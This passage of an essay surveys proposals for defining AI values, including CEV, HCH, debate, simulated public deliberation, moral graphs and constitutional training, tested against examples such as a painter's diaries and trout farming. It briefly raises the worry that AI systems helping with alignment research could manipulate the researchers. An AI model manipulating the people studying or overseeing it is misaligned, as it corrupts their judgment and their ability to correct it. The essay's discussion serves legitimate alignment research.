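They would do better to accept an empty future, or almost anything else the 1% demanded. In a 2023 note, Yudkowsky credited this objection to Thomas Cederborg and agreed that it rules out bargaining of this kind. He added that anyone who can't reliably spot such a problem, possibly including himself, isn't smart enough to implement CEV.

Equal weights are disputed as well. According to a comment on the Arbital article, none of the alternatives, such as weighting people by their current influence or counting everyone who has ever lived, is an obvious point of agreement. Equal weights are supposed to prevent a fight over the AI, but they would drastically reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator, and these people are well placed to start one.

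No one can check an attempt at CEV today, either. The discussion of *Alignment*, a post about telling an AI to do what its user would have wanted, explains why asking a language model may not work. The internet contains many invented examples of what a wise machine would say but no real ones, so a model trained only to continue text would predict another invented one. Further training could make its replies more sensible, but developers have no real extrapolated wishes to compare them with.

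CEV may not need a detailed prediction of each person, however. Yudkowsky thought a population could be easier to predict than an individual, and that it might be enough to know with 99% confidence that between 78% and 82% of people would agree on something. A rough estimate would also reduce the risk of creating conscious people inside the calculation, though he worried that avoiding conscious simulations might bias the result.

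### A disagreement about the dead

A painter asked her two children, Miriam and Daniel, to burn her diaries after her death. Miriam wants to burn them because she thinks the dead have interests and their mother can still be wronged. Daniel thinks nobody is left to wrong, and wants to publish the diaries for historians. CEV is meant to set a few background rules for humanity and leave the details of people's lives alone, so it wouldn't normally settle a family quarrel. But suppose an AI applied it only to Miriam and Daniel.

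The AI would start with what the children don't know. If an undiscovered letter shows that their mother came to hope someone would read the diaries, both children would want to publish them. They would still disagree about the dead, but they would only need to agree on what to do.

If there is no letter, the AI has to predict how thinking and talking together would change them. Miriam might notice that she feels no duty to carry out the wishes of ancient Romans, and Daniel that he would feel cheated if his children made him a promise they meant to break once he was dead. They might eventually agree that children should keep promises to a dying parent, whether or not the dead have interests.

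They might also never agree. Each would then strongly oppose what the other wants to do, and under the 2004 rules the AI would probably keep the diaries locked away. This leaves both options open, but it isn't neutral. If Miriam is right, their mother's request goes unfulfilled for as long as the diaries exist, and if Daniel is right, historians lose something for nobody's benefit.

Their mother is dead, so she has no vote in coherent extrapolated volition. Arbital defends leaving out the dead by saying that the living are a simple group to define, and that their volitions can decide to include the dead if that seems fair. It adds that the dead won't be able to complain, but Miriam argues that someone can be wronged without being able to complain. Leaving out the dead therefore makes Daniel's answer the starting point and allows Miriam's only if the living accept it. Including the dead from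 the start would have favoured Miriam in the same way.

HCH would give each child a separate tree. Miriam's copies could ask how long a dead person's interests last, and whether she cares about her mother's interests or about her own promise. Even if both trees worked as defined, Miriam's might still return "burn them" and Daniel's "publish them".

Someone could then ask each tree what compromise it would accept, such as sealing the diaries for fifty years. That would be a negotiation, and Miriam has little reason to negotiate if the diaries are in her house. A mixed tree, in which her copies can consult his, would help them understand each other, but one person at the top would still give the answer. Debate has a similar problem, because the verdict may depend on which of them is the judge.

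The delegation chain would at first give the same result as CEV. Miriam's AI and Daniel's AI would both avoid irreversible steps while their owners' views develop, so the diaries would stay locked up. But if Miriam's final delegate wants to burn them and Daniel's wants to publish, the definition doesn't specify whose wish prevails.

### What each has in its favour

CEV has an advantage over HCH when the people whose values it uses are unwise. HCH relies on its person being prudent and wise, and most people alive in 1800 would not have met that standard on slavery. Copies of a slaveholder could have consulted one another indefinitely without meeting a slave. CEV would use the views he would hold if he knew how slaves lived and had grown wiser alongside everyone else, including the slaves.

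It may also be easier to agree on before anyone knows the result. An example on Arbital has two scientists who disagree about whether the mass of the electron is $9.1 \times 10^{-28}$ grams or $9.1 \times 10^{-34}$ grams. Neither would let the other program his figure into an AI, and a compromise figure would satisfy neither. But both could accept an AI that works out the mass from the evidence, since each expects the result to match his own figure.

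Yudkowsky makes the same point about people he considers evil. If terrorists were building a superintelligence and sincerely feared making a mistake, he would advise them not to trust their present selves and to extrapolate everyone's wishes. They would have to give him the same advice, since they couldn't expect him to extrapolate only the wishes of people who share their religion. The comparison with physics is imperfect, because an electron's mass doesn't depend on what scientists think, while people's wiser selves may want different things.

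He also explains why he wouldn't start by giving everyone an AI that serves their own volition. Separate individual procedures can't later agree to change the rules that connect them, so the programmers would have to get those rules right the first time. A collective procedure could still decide to let individuals go their own way. This is a serious objection to running HCH for each person and letting the results compete, though it is weaker if people can still make laws together in the ordinary way.

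Amplification's main advantage is that it fills in a step Yudkowsky leaves blank. In the 2004 paper, the AI takes its knowledge of Fred's brain, does "something complicated", and produces his volition. HCH specifies how to get from the question to the answer, so developers can run a small version, read the subquestions and see where it went wrong. They could also give Miriam's and Daniel's trees the same list of subquestions and find the first one on which their answers differ. Both checks are much harder with a huge tree or a model trained to imitate one.

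CEV would offer much less to inspect, partly by design. Yudkowsky thinks an AI running it shouldn't argue with people or even show them its reasoning, because they would stop working out their own philosophies. He does consider a "Last Judge", one person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But good outcomes can look terrible to people from an earlier time. Many Americans in 1800 would have vetoed the America of 2000 after seeing interracial marriages. Without a judge, however, nobody would catch a programming error that led to disaster.

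Arbital describes a further check in case most people turn out to be selfish. The AI would separately extrapolate the wishes of the project's contributors and use them only to approve or reject the result for everyone. After a rejection, the AI would try again without the parts of people's volitions that would ignore everyone else if they had unchecked power. A second rejection would end the project safely. This check protects against a cruel majority, but it gives the contributors a veto that nobody else has, which weakens the claim that CEV treats everyone alike.

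Developers could use amplification to estimate CEV by asking a tree what humanity would want if people knew more and had grown wiser together. The reply would be H's considered opinion about everyone else's volitions, which might be well informed but would still depend on her present prudence.

### Leaving the reflection to people

Some researchers would rather not have an AI produce the final answer. In *How is ARC planning to use ELK?*, a discussion of the Alignment Research Center's work on getting AI systems to report what they know, Christiano wrote that the alignment solution he was working on "isn't a substitute for people deciding how they want to reflect". He would be happy if AI gave people the time and safety to work out what they want, and kept their options open in the meantime. People should also decide when and how AI takes part in their reflection. Otherwise, competition may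 force them to deploy AI quickly and accept whatever it does to their values.

He added that every proposal he had seen for AI to replace ordinary moral deliberation seemed really bad to him. This is consistent with his having invented HCH and the delegation chain, because the chain is meant to guide an AI's actions while the people in it go on thinking for themselves.

Rohin Shah takes a similar view. He prefers indirect approaches to defining values, by which he means leaving the question to future humans rather than building into an AI a particular mechanism that eventually produces a definition. In one scenario he describes, everyone gets an AI that serves them, scarcity ends, and society then works out what it cares about. Shah responded to the objection that leaving the question to future humans is also a mechanism somebody has to choose. He said the choice could be as small as taking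 no action and letting future humanity decide.

That works only if the people who decide later have as much freedom as people do now. In the same discussion with Christiano, a commenter pointed out that some people truly want to hurt others to get ahead and would resist attempts to change this. AI systems that serve these people's wishes could help them do it long before society has finished reflecting. In his answer about time and safety, Christiano doesn't say who would restrain them.

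The painter's children face a small version of this problem. An AI that protected their reflection would keep the diaries dry, search for a letter from their mother and help each child understand the other. But if Miriam asks her own AI to burn the diaries tonight, it must either refuse or end the discussion for both children by burning them. A rule against irreversible steps would save the diaries, but it would also give Daniel the delay he wants, and Miriam never agreed to it.

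## Whether reflection converges and how its results could be checked

CEV acts only where people's extrapolated wishes agree, which allows for the possibility that Miriam and Daniel never will. But even Miriam alone might reach different conclusions. Given a thousand years to reflect in good company, she might decide to burn the diaries or to publish them, depending on which book she read first. In that case, there is no single answer to what she would conclude on reflection, and any answer a procedure gives depends partly on its design.

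### Why one person may have many ideal selves

David Sobel (1994) criticized ideal-advisor accounts like Railton's. He argued that a fully informed advisor would have to know many different lives from the inside, but that some lives depend on ignorance of the others. One of his examples is an Amish person who doesn't know what else society has to offer. An advisor who remembers being a banker and a sailor can't experience that life in the same way. She could perhaps live each life in turn, forget it, and recover all the memories at the end, but what she then wanted would depend on how her mind coped with suddenly remembering thousands of lives.

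Connie Rosati (1995) added that fully appreciating a fact can require a certain kind of character. A timid person and a reckless one notice different things about danger, and nobody can be both at once. So whoever describes the ideal advisor has to choose a temperament for her, and that choice will affect her advice.

This is less of a problem for a simple machine. If a chess program's goal is written in one place, engineers can make the program faster and better informed and then check that the goal hasn't changed. A person's values are spread across habits, reactions and principles that partly conflict, so there is no comparable goal to hold fixed while improving everything else. More facts may not resolve the conflicts. The minister might learn everything about trout, including how long one takes to suffocate, and still not know how much to care. She also has to decide how far a simple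 principle should override a strong reaction to a particular case, which Rawls's method of mutual adjustment doesn't specify.

Designers have to choose which arguments the person reflecting hears first, who helps her and when she stops. Each choice can affect the result, even if it is reasonable.

### Two arguments in opposite orders

Suppose the trout farms have improved, so that the fish live well and die painlessly. The minister is torn between two principles. On the individual principle, killing a creature with a good life ahead of it wrongs that creature, and no benefit to another creature makes up for this. On the total principle, what matters is how much good life there is. She then hears two arguments:

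- The newborn argument: a newborn baby has no plans for its future, yet killing it painlessly would be a terrible thing to do. So a lack of plans doesn't make painless killing harmless.
- The replacement argument: farmed trout exist only because people eat them, and the farm replaces each one it kills. So closing good farms would leave fewer good lives.

Both arguments can be sound, because their conclusions are compatible. If the minister hears the newborn argument first, she explains it with the individual principle. When she then hears the replacement argument, she agrees that closing the farms would mean fewer good lives, but answers that a new trout doesn't compensate the dead one. She bans the farms. If she hears the replacement argument first, she adopts the total principle. The newborn argument doesn't trouble her much, because killing a baby destroys a long life that nothing replaces.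 She allows the farms. Either way, she accepts both conclusions, and her beliefs are consistent.

A numerical example shows when the order matters. Suppose she starts with 50% confidence in each principle, the newborn argument favours the individual principle by 3 to 1, and the replacement argument favours the total principle by 3 to 1. If she follows the standard rules of probability, she multiplies the odds, and the order makes no difference. Now suppose she partly discounts any argument against the principle she currently favours, so that it counts as only $\sqrt{3}$ to 1, or about 1.7 to 1.

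| How she weighs arguments | Heard first | Confidence in the individual principle after one argument | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly | Newborn | 75% | 50% |
| Evenly | Replacement | 25% | 50% |
| With a discount | Newborn | 75% | 63% |
| With a discount | Replacement | 25% | 37% |

A defender of idealized reflection can say that the discount is a bias an idealized minister wouldn't have. This is a good reply if there is a neutral fact about how strongly each argument supports each principle. But the replacement argument is impressive mainly to someone who already thinks that adding up lives is the right way to compare outcomes. If the minister is still trying to settle her standards for judging arguments, nobody can supply the "3 to 1" independently of them. Even without the bias, she ends up at 50% and still has to decide about the farms.

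HCH would hide how the answer depends on the order in which H considers the arguments. H is a fixed person with fixed habits, so the tree returns one answer. It might return "ban the farms" because H happens to think of newborns before replacement, and the user would see no sign of this. H could ask two copies to consider the arguments in opposite orders, and they would return with different principles. She would still have to choose between them, and her choice could depend on which report she read first.

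In a debate, Alice would use the newborn argument and Bob the replacement argument, and whoever spoke first would win. Developers could detect this by running the debate again in the reverse order. If they chose the order at random during training, each answer would win about half the time, and the model would learn nothing about which was better. A debater could honestly answer that the verdict depends on the order and ask for a second run to show it, but only if the rules let her win with that answer.

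### What people can do when reflection diverges

Divergence may matter less if most of the possible outcomes agree on important points. Imagine running the minister's reflection 100 times with different helpers and orders. In 55 runs she bans all trout farming, in 45 she allows the improved farms, and in all 100 she condemns letting fish suffocate slowly. She can stop the suffocation now and keep thinking about whether to allow the improved farms. Vague concepts are often useful in the same way, since some people are clearly bald even though nobody can say exactly where baldness begins.

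An AI could also report the whole result, including the split, instead of choosing a winner. This would give the minister far more information than "ban the farms". But the 55 to 45 split doesn't measure how likely the ban is to be right. It depends on which procedures the designers included, and adding more utilitarian helpers would probably change it.

Another reply is that she can choose a procedure she endorses, but it is unclear which version of her should choose. Her present self may be as torn about procedures as she is about trout, or may pick a bad one, such as one that excludes new arguments after a week. Letting her idealized self choose is circular, because someone first has to say how to idealize her. Her approval afterwards isn't enough either, since successful brainwashing would also produce it. She could add more supervision, with ten copies of herself checking each step for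 a thousand years, but there seems to be no reason to use ten copies rather than a hundred.

She can end this regress by making a decision. On this view, her possible future selves are advisers, and she may listen to some and reject others, even the self she would become under conditions she once called ideal. This is sensible for a person who wants advice, but less helpful to someone defining value for an AI, because the definition has to specify in advance which adviser the AI should follow.

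How much a person should defer to a reflection procedure also depends on how settled her values already are. Some people argue that it is always rational to bet on convergence, because one gains by following good procedures if they all lead to the same conclusions and loses nothing if they don't. Lukas Gloor, who has written a series of essays on moral anti-realism, rejects the claim that nothing is lost. Someone with firm convictions can lose a great deal if an arbitrary procedure leads her to values she would now hate. People who know they want to help others, but not exactly what helping consists of, have more to gain. They could use a conservative procedure that fills in the details and keeps the main commitment.

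### What depends on metaethics

Moral realists think that moral questions have answers that don't depend on anyone's attitudes. If they are right, there may be a fact about whether it is wrong to kill a well-treated trout, and a procedure that every human endorses could still get the answer wrong. The quality of the values that reflection starts from then matters as much as the quality of the reflection. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, think it far from obvious that AI should be aligned with human preferences, and they point out that humanity includes sociopaths and sadists.

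Anti-realists deny that such independent answers exist. For them, the minister's reflection can still go wrong by her own standards, for example if someone lies to her about what trout feel. Apart from such errors, they have to decide whose endorsement counts, and when. Suppose she is considering a year's work on a trout farm and knows that nearly everyone who does this stops caring about fish. She now regards that change as a kind of numbness, but after the year she would say she had dropped a sentimental mistake. A realist can say that one of these descriptions may be correct, though it may be hard to find out which. An anti-realist has to say whether her judgment before the year or after it has authority, and learning more about trout won't settle that.

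This affects what someone should ask an AI to do. In an interview published by Forethought, a research organization, Matthew Adelstein, who writes about ethics as Bentham's Bulldog, discussed whether to tell AI systems to do what is objectively good or what humans would want on reflection. He leaned towards the former and expected the two to converge in the end. If they don't, telling an AI to do what is objectively good is risky, because it might find no objective good, or "discover" one that no human could recognize, and humans would have no agreed way to tell it that it was mistaken.

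An undecided person can't easily tell from introspection whether she is unsure of a fact or torn between two ways of reasoning, because the two may feel much the same. More investigation helps if she is unsure of a fact, but if she is torn between ways of reasoning, she may have to choose one.

### Testing a procedure without an answer key

Developers can test a maths program against known answers, but they have none for questions about values, such as how people should treat trout, so they have to look for indirect signs that a reflection procedure works.

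Developers could check the results of reflection by running several different procedures and seeing whether they agree. If five procedures answer a yes-or-no question independently, each is right 70% of the time, and both answers were equally likely to begin with, a unanimous answer is about 98.6% likely to be right. But if one time in five all the procedures repeat the same verdict because of something they share, such as their training data, a unanimous answer is only about 82% likely to be right. Language models do share many of their mistakes, so the lower figure is probably closer to what developers should expect, though both figures are based on invented numbers.

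In the discussion of *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, a 2019 essay by Dai, a commenter proposed a slower version of this test. Researchers would keep improving models of philosophical reasoning and check whether the models continued to agree with one another and with protected groups of human thinkers. Their answers could differ as long as the other models judged them acceptable and not disastrous. Dai replied that all the models might fail on a whole class of philosophical problems that nobody had yet thought of and so would not know to test. For an anti-realist, agreement instead shows that the result doesn't depend much on which of these procedures one chooses. That is useful to know, but procedures chosen by similar people may agree only because those people are similar.

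Reordering the arguments tests for the problem the minister had. Ten arguments can be arranged in more than 3.6 million orders, but developers can test a random sample. If 5% of the orders lead to a different conclusion, 60 random orders have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. This test is much easier to run on an AI than on a person, because developers can start a fresh copy of the model for each order, whereas a person remembers the arguments they have already heard. However, a procedure can reach the same conclusion every time without judging well, either because it ignores every argument or because it always drifts to the same memetic attractor.

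Developers could also test the procedure on a historical case. They could train a model only on text written before, say, 1750, let it reflect, and ask it about slavery. If it moved towards abolition using premises that people of the time accepted, this would be some evidence that the procedure can correct an error shared by most of the society that produced the training text. An ordinary modern model would not work for this test, because its training data includes the outcome of the debate. Even in 1750 some people opposed slavery, so the model might only repeat a minority view. The test would also need to include moral beliefs that people held then and still hold, such as the belief that parents should care for their children. Otherwise a procedure could pass by rejecting whatever most people thought.

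People today decide which changes count as progress, as in the example of Archimedes, so a procedure with better judgment than ours could fail the test. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes that people can study how moral thinking has changed and where a consensus has formed. That doesn't settle whether the consensus is right, so to him it feels much less like "ground truth" than an experimental result does.

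Finally, developers can pick methods of reasoning that succeed in fields with right answers. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog describes such a plan from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train several superintelligent systems with different "epistemic constitutions", or broad rules for forming beliefs. One system might trust intuitions about particular cases, while another might prefer simple theories. The developers would see which systems did best at mathematics, physical science and forecasting, and then ask those systems about ethics.

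The plan would probably remove much bad reasoning, including overconfidence and the neglect of large numbers. But methods that work well in one field may work poorly in another. Suppose the winning system distrusts intuition and prefers simple theories, because people's intuitions about physics are often wrong and the laws of physics are often simple. Asked about trout, it might choose the total principle and dismiss the minister's reaction to killing a newborn as noise. A realist could defend this if moral truths are also simple. For an anti-realist, the reaction may be part of what the theory has to fit, so dismissing it would be a mistake. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that the plan could fail if ethics requires the right starting intuitions, but thinks it comes about as close as anyone can get.

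He also describes a process in which human philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, and each generation of systems then grades the next. This relies on good philosophy being easier to recognize than to produce. That is often true, since many people can tell when a philosopher is better than they are. It may stop being true at some level, and in the Forethought interview the host, Fin Moorhouse, doubted that repeated self-evaluation would work as well as it needed to. The graders could also prefer arguments written in their own style and pass that preference on to each new generation. Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is about a 60% chance that the world could in principle build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions.

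### Philosophical difficulty

Dai has argued for a long time that this kind of uncertainty is dangerous in itself. A good long-term future seems to require right answers to many philosophical questions that people find very hard. Dai (2019), in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, lists the ways he knows of in which this could go well:

1. People solve all the important problems in advance and program the solutions into the AI.
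2. They solve metaphilosophy, meaning that they come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program that.
3. The AI learns philosophical reasoning from humans or uses simulated humans.
4. Everyone agrees to stop technological progress after AI but before space colonization, and people spend thousands or millions of years thinking.
5. AI systems remain under their users' control and protect those who care about philosophy until they have found the answers.

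Training a model to imitate HCH is an example of learning from humans, and Christiano's hope that AI will give people time to think is close to the last route on Dai's list. Dai claims that each route is hard because of competition, poor coordination and the human safety problems he described earlier, so something is likely to go wrong on any of them. One reader objected that a list of known routes shows only a lack of imagination. Dai answered that if every plausible approach to a problem looks difficult after years of work, this is evidence that the problem is difficult. Another reader asked whether the future could be pretty good without full answers. Dai agreed that there was a significant chance of this, but didn't want to rely on it.

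Dai's *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* explains why he expects philosophy to be slow. A proof can settle a mathematical question, perhaps after a few rounds of finding and fixing flaws. In philosophy, people keep producing new arguments and counterarguments, and there may be no fixed number of rounds that settles every question. Dai compares this to a type of computer, described by Jürgen Schmidhuber, that can revise its output. The computer solves a problem if it eventually stops revising and its last answer is right, but someone watching never knows whether the current answer is final.

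This is a serious difficulty for HCH and debate, because both have to stop at some point. Even if HCH condemned trout farming at every depth from six to forty, an argument that takes forty-one levels to develop could still reverse the answer.

Dai also divides philosophical reasoning into three parts: thinking of new arguments, evaluating arguments, and changing how one does both in response to what one has heard. Developers may want to train a model of only the evaluation and then search for the arguments it rates most highly, which resembles training debaters against a model of the judge. Dai thinks this has some chance of working, but doesn't see how anyone could be confident that leaving out the other two parts is safe. A model would have few examples to learn from of how people come up with new ideas, and nobody can directly observe how a person's way of thinking changes.

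Rohin Shah was more hopeful, and favoured the route that keeps AI under its users' control. He thought that careful users would worry about value drift and that an obedient AI would take care not to corrupt them. Dai answered that the AI might have to ask users about many things it was unsure of, and that these questions could corrupt them. Shah suggested that the AI hold back dangerous questions until it and the user had worked out a theory of which ones were safe. Dai replied that solving metaphilosophy is a philosophical problem, so an AI that isn't already good at philosophy may help little with it while greatly speeding up technology.

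They also disagreed about whether the gap between technology and philosophy will grow. Dai expects companies to spend more on technical ability because customers will pay more for it. Shah guessed that AI might narrow the gap, since humans are only just capable of philosophy and there may be more room for improvement. He called these intuitions fragile and probably wrong. Dai's argument seems stronger to me as a forecast of what companies will choose to do, but we can't infer from it how much philosophical skill they will get as a by-product.

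### Human-like philosophy

Carlsmith, who works on the values of Anthropic's model Claude but writes for himself, agrees with much of this but is more hopeful. He thinks philosophy matters to AI because it is how people extend their concepts to unfamiliar cases. An AI will often have to decide what counts as honest or harmful in situations that no human has faced. There may be no objectively correct way to do this, but people can still care that AIs do it their way. By "human-like philosophy" he means the kind that humans would endorse on reflection. He grants that different humans might endorse different kinds, and compares this to the familiar question of whom an AI should be aligned with.

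He distinguishes the ability to do such philosophy from the disposition to do it. A sufficiently advanced AI will probably have the ability, since it will understand human reasoning better than people do. Making it reason that way when it acts is harder. If human ethics is partly an accident of human psychology, training in science and mathematics may not produce the disposition.

Carlsmith is hopeful largely because he sets a lower standard. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), he argues that developers should build systems that follow instructions safely, rather than an AI whose values are so exactly right that people could let it run the future without correction. Instruction-following systems can tolerate more error. An image classifier can be reliable enough to use even if it doesn't match human judgment on every strange picture. People also get philosophical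 questions wrong all the time without disastrous results. A mistake becomes catastrophic when it leads humanity permanently down the wrong path.

The main disagreement with Dai is largely about whether people can notice and reverse their moral mistakes. If they can, they don't need a procedure that is guaranteed to converge. But if competition or persuasion makes the mistakes permanent, being able to correct an AI in principle won't help much.

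Carlsmith proposes several things that developers can do now. They can collect examples of people reasoning well about real decisions, have skilled philosophers evaluate the reasoning of AI systems, and use AI assistance to judge arguments that are too hard for humans alone. They can also let models reflect on their own ethical views in a contained setting and study which views the models reach. Such experiments could measure path dependence directly, though developers would still have to decide which of those views to trust.

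He would leave many of the most delicate questions until safe AI systems can help with them, but he worries that the question of manipulation can't wait, because even the systems that help with this research will probably be able to manipulate the researchers. An AI that wants to avoid manipulating people can't always ask them where the limits are, since the case may be too complicated to explain or there may be no time. And if the AI can foresee that the minister will call a conversation acceptable under one description and manipulative under another, it has to choose a description before it can ask.

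## Simulating public deliberation with language models

An AI that can't stop to ask people where a moral limit lies could try to predict what they would say after talking it over. In *A proposal for importing society's values* (2023), Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, suggested training language models to make such predictions. The essay is subtitled "Building towards Coherent Extrapolated Volition with language models".

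Leike was concerned with decisions that affect all of an AI's users, such as whether a chatbot should refuse to tell a racist joke or what it should say about abortion. Technology companies mostly make these decisions themselves, and he worried that commercial incentives would determine them unless someone set up a better process. He wanted to borrow from deliberative democracy, in which a "minipublic" of randomly chosen citizens learns about an issue, discusses it and reaches a decision.

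A reasonably representative minipublic takes weeks or months and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, while a company training a chatbot may have millions of small questions about values to answer. Citizens could write the principles for an AI, but they couldn't judge every example that developers use to train it on those principles. Leike calculated that a dollar would pay for a 2023 model to simulate a discussion lasting dozens of hours. He meant this as a cheap approximation for the small questions and wanted people to keep making the important decisions.

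### From a recorded discussion to a simulated one

The proposal has four steps:

1. Developers collect value questions, such as grey areas in a chatbot's content policy. They leave out questions of pure fact or mathematics.
2. They hire people from varied backgrounds to deliberate on these questions with the help of AI assistants, and record the discussions and the results.
3. They train a language model to imitate each participant, given a description of that person's background.
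4. When a new question comes up, copies of the model with different backgrounds deliberate on it, and a voting rule or a negotiated compromise turns the discussion into an answer.

Every step involves extrapolation. The first assumes that later questions will resemble the ones collected. The second treats a small group as representative of everybody, and its members' views after a limited discussion as their considered views. The third resembles distillation, because a fast model learns to imitate a slow process. Unlike the model in iterated amplification, this one has to imitate whole conversations, including the moments when people change their minds. The fourth extends the result to questions nobody discussed and to people who took no part. Leike noted that the model could even simulate a subgroup with no members, and gave the example of Asian transgender men born in Sweden in the 1950s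 who like Greg Egan's novels.

In the second step, Leike wanted AI to do as much of the intellectual work as possible so that people could concentrate on their values. One assistant would write a neutral, Wikipedia-style overview of the question and answer factual questions. Another could moderate. This makes the record depend on the assistants, because a slanted overview would affect people's conclusions, which the model would then learn as the public's own. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx had 4,088 Americans discuss 65 policy proposals with six current language models, and found that the models substantially influenced their opinions. They propose judging such influence by comparing it with how opinions changed in real deliberative polls, which survey a sample of the public before and after discussion.

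Each participant would also write a page or two about whatever shaped their opinions, such as their upbringing, politics and firm moral beliefs. Leike thought demographic labels were a poor substitute, because people in the same group often disagree.

Developers could check the imitation in three ways. They could measure how well the model predicts a participant's exact words, but this mostly tests phrasing. They could ask participants how well the model represents them. Or they could hold a real minipublic on a new question and compare its decision with the simulated one. Leike considered this last test the closest to what matters, but also the most expensive.

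The voting rule strongly affects the outcome. A simple majority can override a minority that cares intensely, so Leike also considered quadratic voting, in which people can buy extra votes on an issue at a steeply rising price. Real voters could trade votes on a black market, but developers can prevent simulated voters from doing so. He suggested rerunning each deliberation with different participants and voting rules to see whether the answer changed.

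Despite the subtitle, the proposal falls well short of CEV. Implementing CEV would require simulated people who keep learning and revising their views, so that the simulation produces moral progress of its own. Leike wanted to represent what people value now. If their values changed, developers would record new deliberations and retrain the model. He accepted that moral progress would then be no faster than it is among humans. He also noted that harder questions would require cleverer simulated people, but that education tends to change people's values, so a better-educated simulation might no longer represent the person it copied.

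### A birthday message from a dead mother

Suppose a widower asks a chatbot to write birthday messages to his nine-year-old daughter in the voice of her dead mother, and the chatbot refuses. Leike imagined a button beside each reply that lets a user contest it. The widower presses the button, and a simulated minipublic begins to deliberate.

One of its members is based on Ruth, a nurse who lost her father when she was ten. Ruth took part in two of the recorded discussions. In one, about chatbots that impersonate living people, she opposed the practice entirely until another participant persuaded her it was acceptable with the person's consent. In the other, she argued that adults should be truthful with children about death.

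The mother agreed to the messages before she died, so what Ruth said about consent favours writing them. What Ruth said about truthfulness counts against it, because the girl might think her mother is still writing to her. Ruth didn't have to choose between them in either recorded discussion, so the record doesn't show how she ranks them. The model can write a convincing speech in Ruth's voice for either side.

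Then another simulated member describes a family that kept a mother's letters and read one aloud every year. The model has to predict whether this would move the real Ruth. The record shows her changing her mind only once, and a single case isn't enough to determine whether she was moved by the argument, the person making it, or a wish to get along with the group. The simulation therefore has the least evidence about how participants change each other's minds, which is what makes it a deliberation instead of a survey. Leike listed this among the drawbacks, saying it was technically hard to make simulated participants learn about a new topic and change their minds as people do.

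Developers could telephone Ruth and ask her. Leike wanted regular checks like this to keep the simulation from going badly wrong, and pointed out that they work only when the simulated background belongs to a real person who can be asked to deliberate. If the simulation included an invented member, such as a man whose religion encourages children to speak to dead parents, nobody could confirm or correct what the model had him say.

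### The moral graph and constitutional training

The Meaning Alignment Institute, a non-profit research organization, starts from people's reasons instead of their discussions. In *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, the Institute warns that language models will replace people in military, political and financial chains of command. Some of those people now use their discretion to refuse harmful orders. Models trained only to meet their bosses' objectives would remove that protection, so the Institute wants to train models on human wisdom.

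Its method produces a moral graph. A chatbot asks a participant how an AI should respond in a difficult situation, and keeps asking questions until it can describe the value behind the answer. The description lists what a person with this value pays attention to when choosing. For the birthday messages, one participant's value might be to notice what comforts the child, and another's to notice whether she will be able to trust her father later. Other participants then read a short story about someone who moved from the first value to the second, and say whether that person became wiser. If enough of them say yes, the graph gains an arrow from the first value to the second, labelled with the context in which it holds. An AI facing a similar request would act on the values that the arrows lead to.

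The arrows directly record which changes in values people endorse, and idealized reflection depends on such judgments. A value can rank highly even if few people started with it, as long as others recognize it as wiser. But each arrow covers only one small step, so people might approve of every step, as in a chain of delegates, and still be dismayed by the result. A language model also writes the stories, so participants could approve a change because its story is well told when they would have rejected the same change in plainer words.

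In constitutional training, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, the model does most of the reflecting. It answers a prompt, critiques its answer against a written principle, and rewrites it. Developers train the model on the rewritten answers. The model then compares pairs of answers using the same principles, and developers use its preferences as the reward for further training.

| | Simulated deliberation | Moral graph | Constitutional training |
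|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Recorded discussions and participants' backgrounds | Interviews, and judgments about which value is wiser | Written principles and prompts |
| Who reflects | People, then a model that imitates them | People, with a chatbot's help | The model |
| Output | A discussion and a decision on a new question | A map of values for different contexts | A model trained to follow the principles |
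| How it reaches new cases | By predicting what people would say | By finding a similar context | By interpreting the principles |

Unlike Rawls's mutual adjustment, constitutional training changes the model's answers to fit the principles but leaves the principles fixed until their authors revise them. If a principle against impersonation gave a cruel result for the widower's daughter, the model could write a gentler refusal, but it couldn't remove the principle.

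Anthropic's later text, *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), gives the model more room to reason about ethics. Amanda Askell wrote most of it, and Carlsmith wrote significant parts. The document describes ethics as "an open intellectual domain that we are mutually discovering", and says Claude should bring the same rigour and humility to moral questions as to empirical ones. Stephen Downes (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, wondered how many people would accept this as an account of their own ethics.

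Anthropic does not forecast where humanity's ethical traditions might lead. It describes them as still growing and finding ways to do better by their own standards, and it wants Claude's ethics to be capable of the same growth, not limited by the mistakes of Anthropic or of the present time. It leaves open whether moral words refer to an objective truth, a human consensus, or something less tidy. Anthropic says Claude may reach new and controversial conclusions, but should have a strong default of behaving conventionally and should treat a conflict with norms that most people share as a sign that its reasoning has gone wrong. If Claude does come to understand ethics better than people do, it should try to persuade them by legitimate argument.

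This differs sharply from CEV, where the extrapolated result would govern what the AI does. An AI in ancient Syracuse that followed Anthropic's rule could have questioned slavery in conversation, but would have been very reluctant to act on its doubts. This caution is a drawback when convention is wrong, but it protects people when the model's reasoning is wrong, which is the more likely case while nobody can check that reasoning well.

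### How closely models imitate considered opinion

A sceptic would expect a simulated minipublic to reproduce either the average opinion in the model's training data or the model's own slant, whatever backgrounds developers give the personas. The most thorough recent test largely supports this for models without special training. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) gave 640 Korean personas eight policy questions from national surveys. With their main model, GPT-6-sol, the share of personas favouring a position differed from the share of survey respondents by an average of 29 percentage points across demographic groups. When one group was more favourable than another in the survey, the personas showed the same difference in direction in 49 of 110 comparisons and the opposite in 51, about what chance would produce.

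The personas were also too alike. With the original questionnaire, two personas of the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same pair of options 46 to 47% of the time, compared with 4 to 8% for two real people. Giving each persona a life story as well as demographic details didn't reduce the average error.

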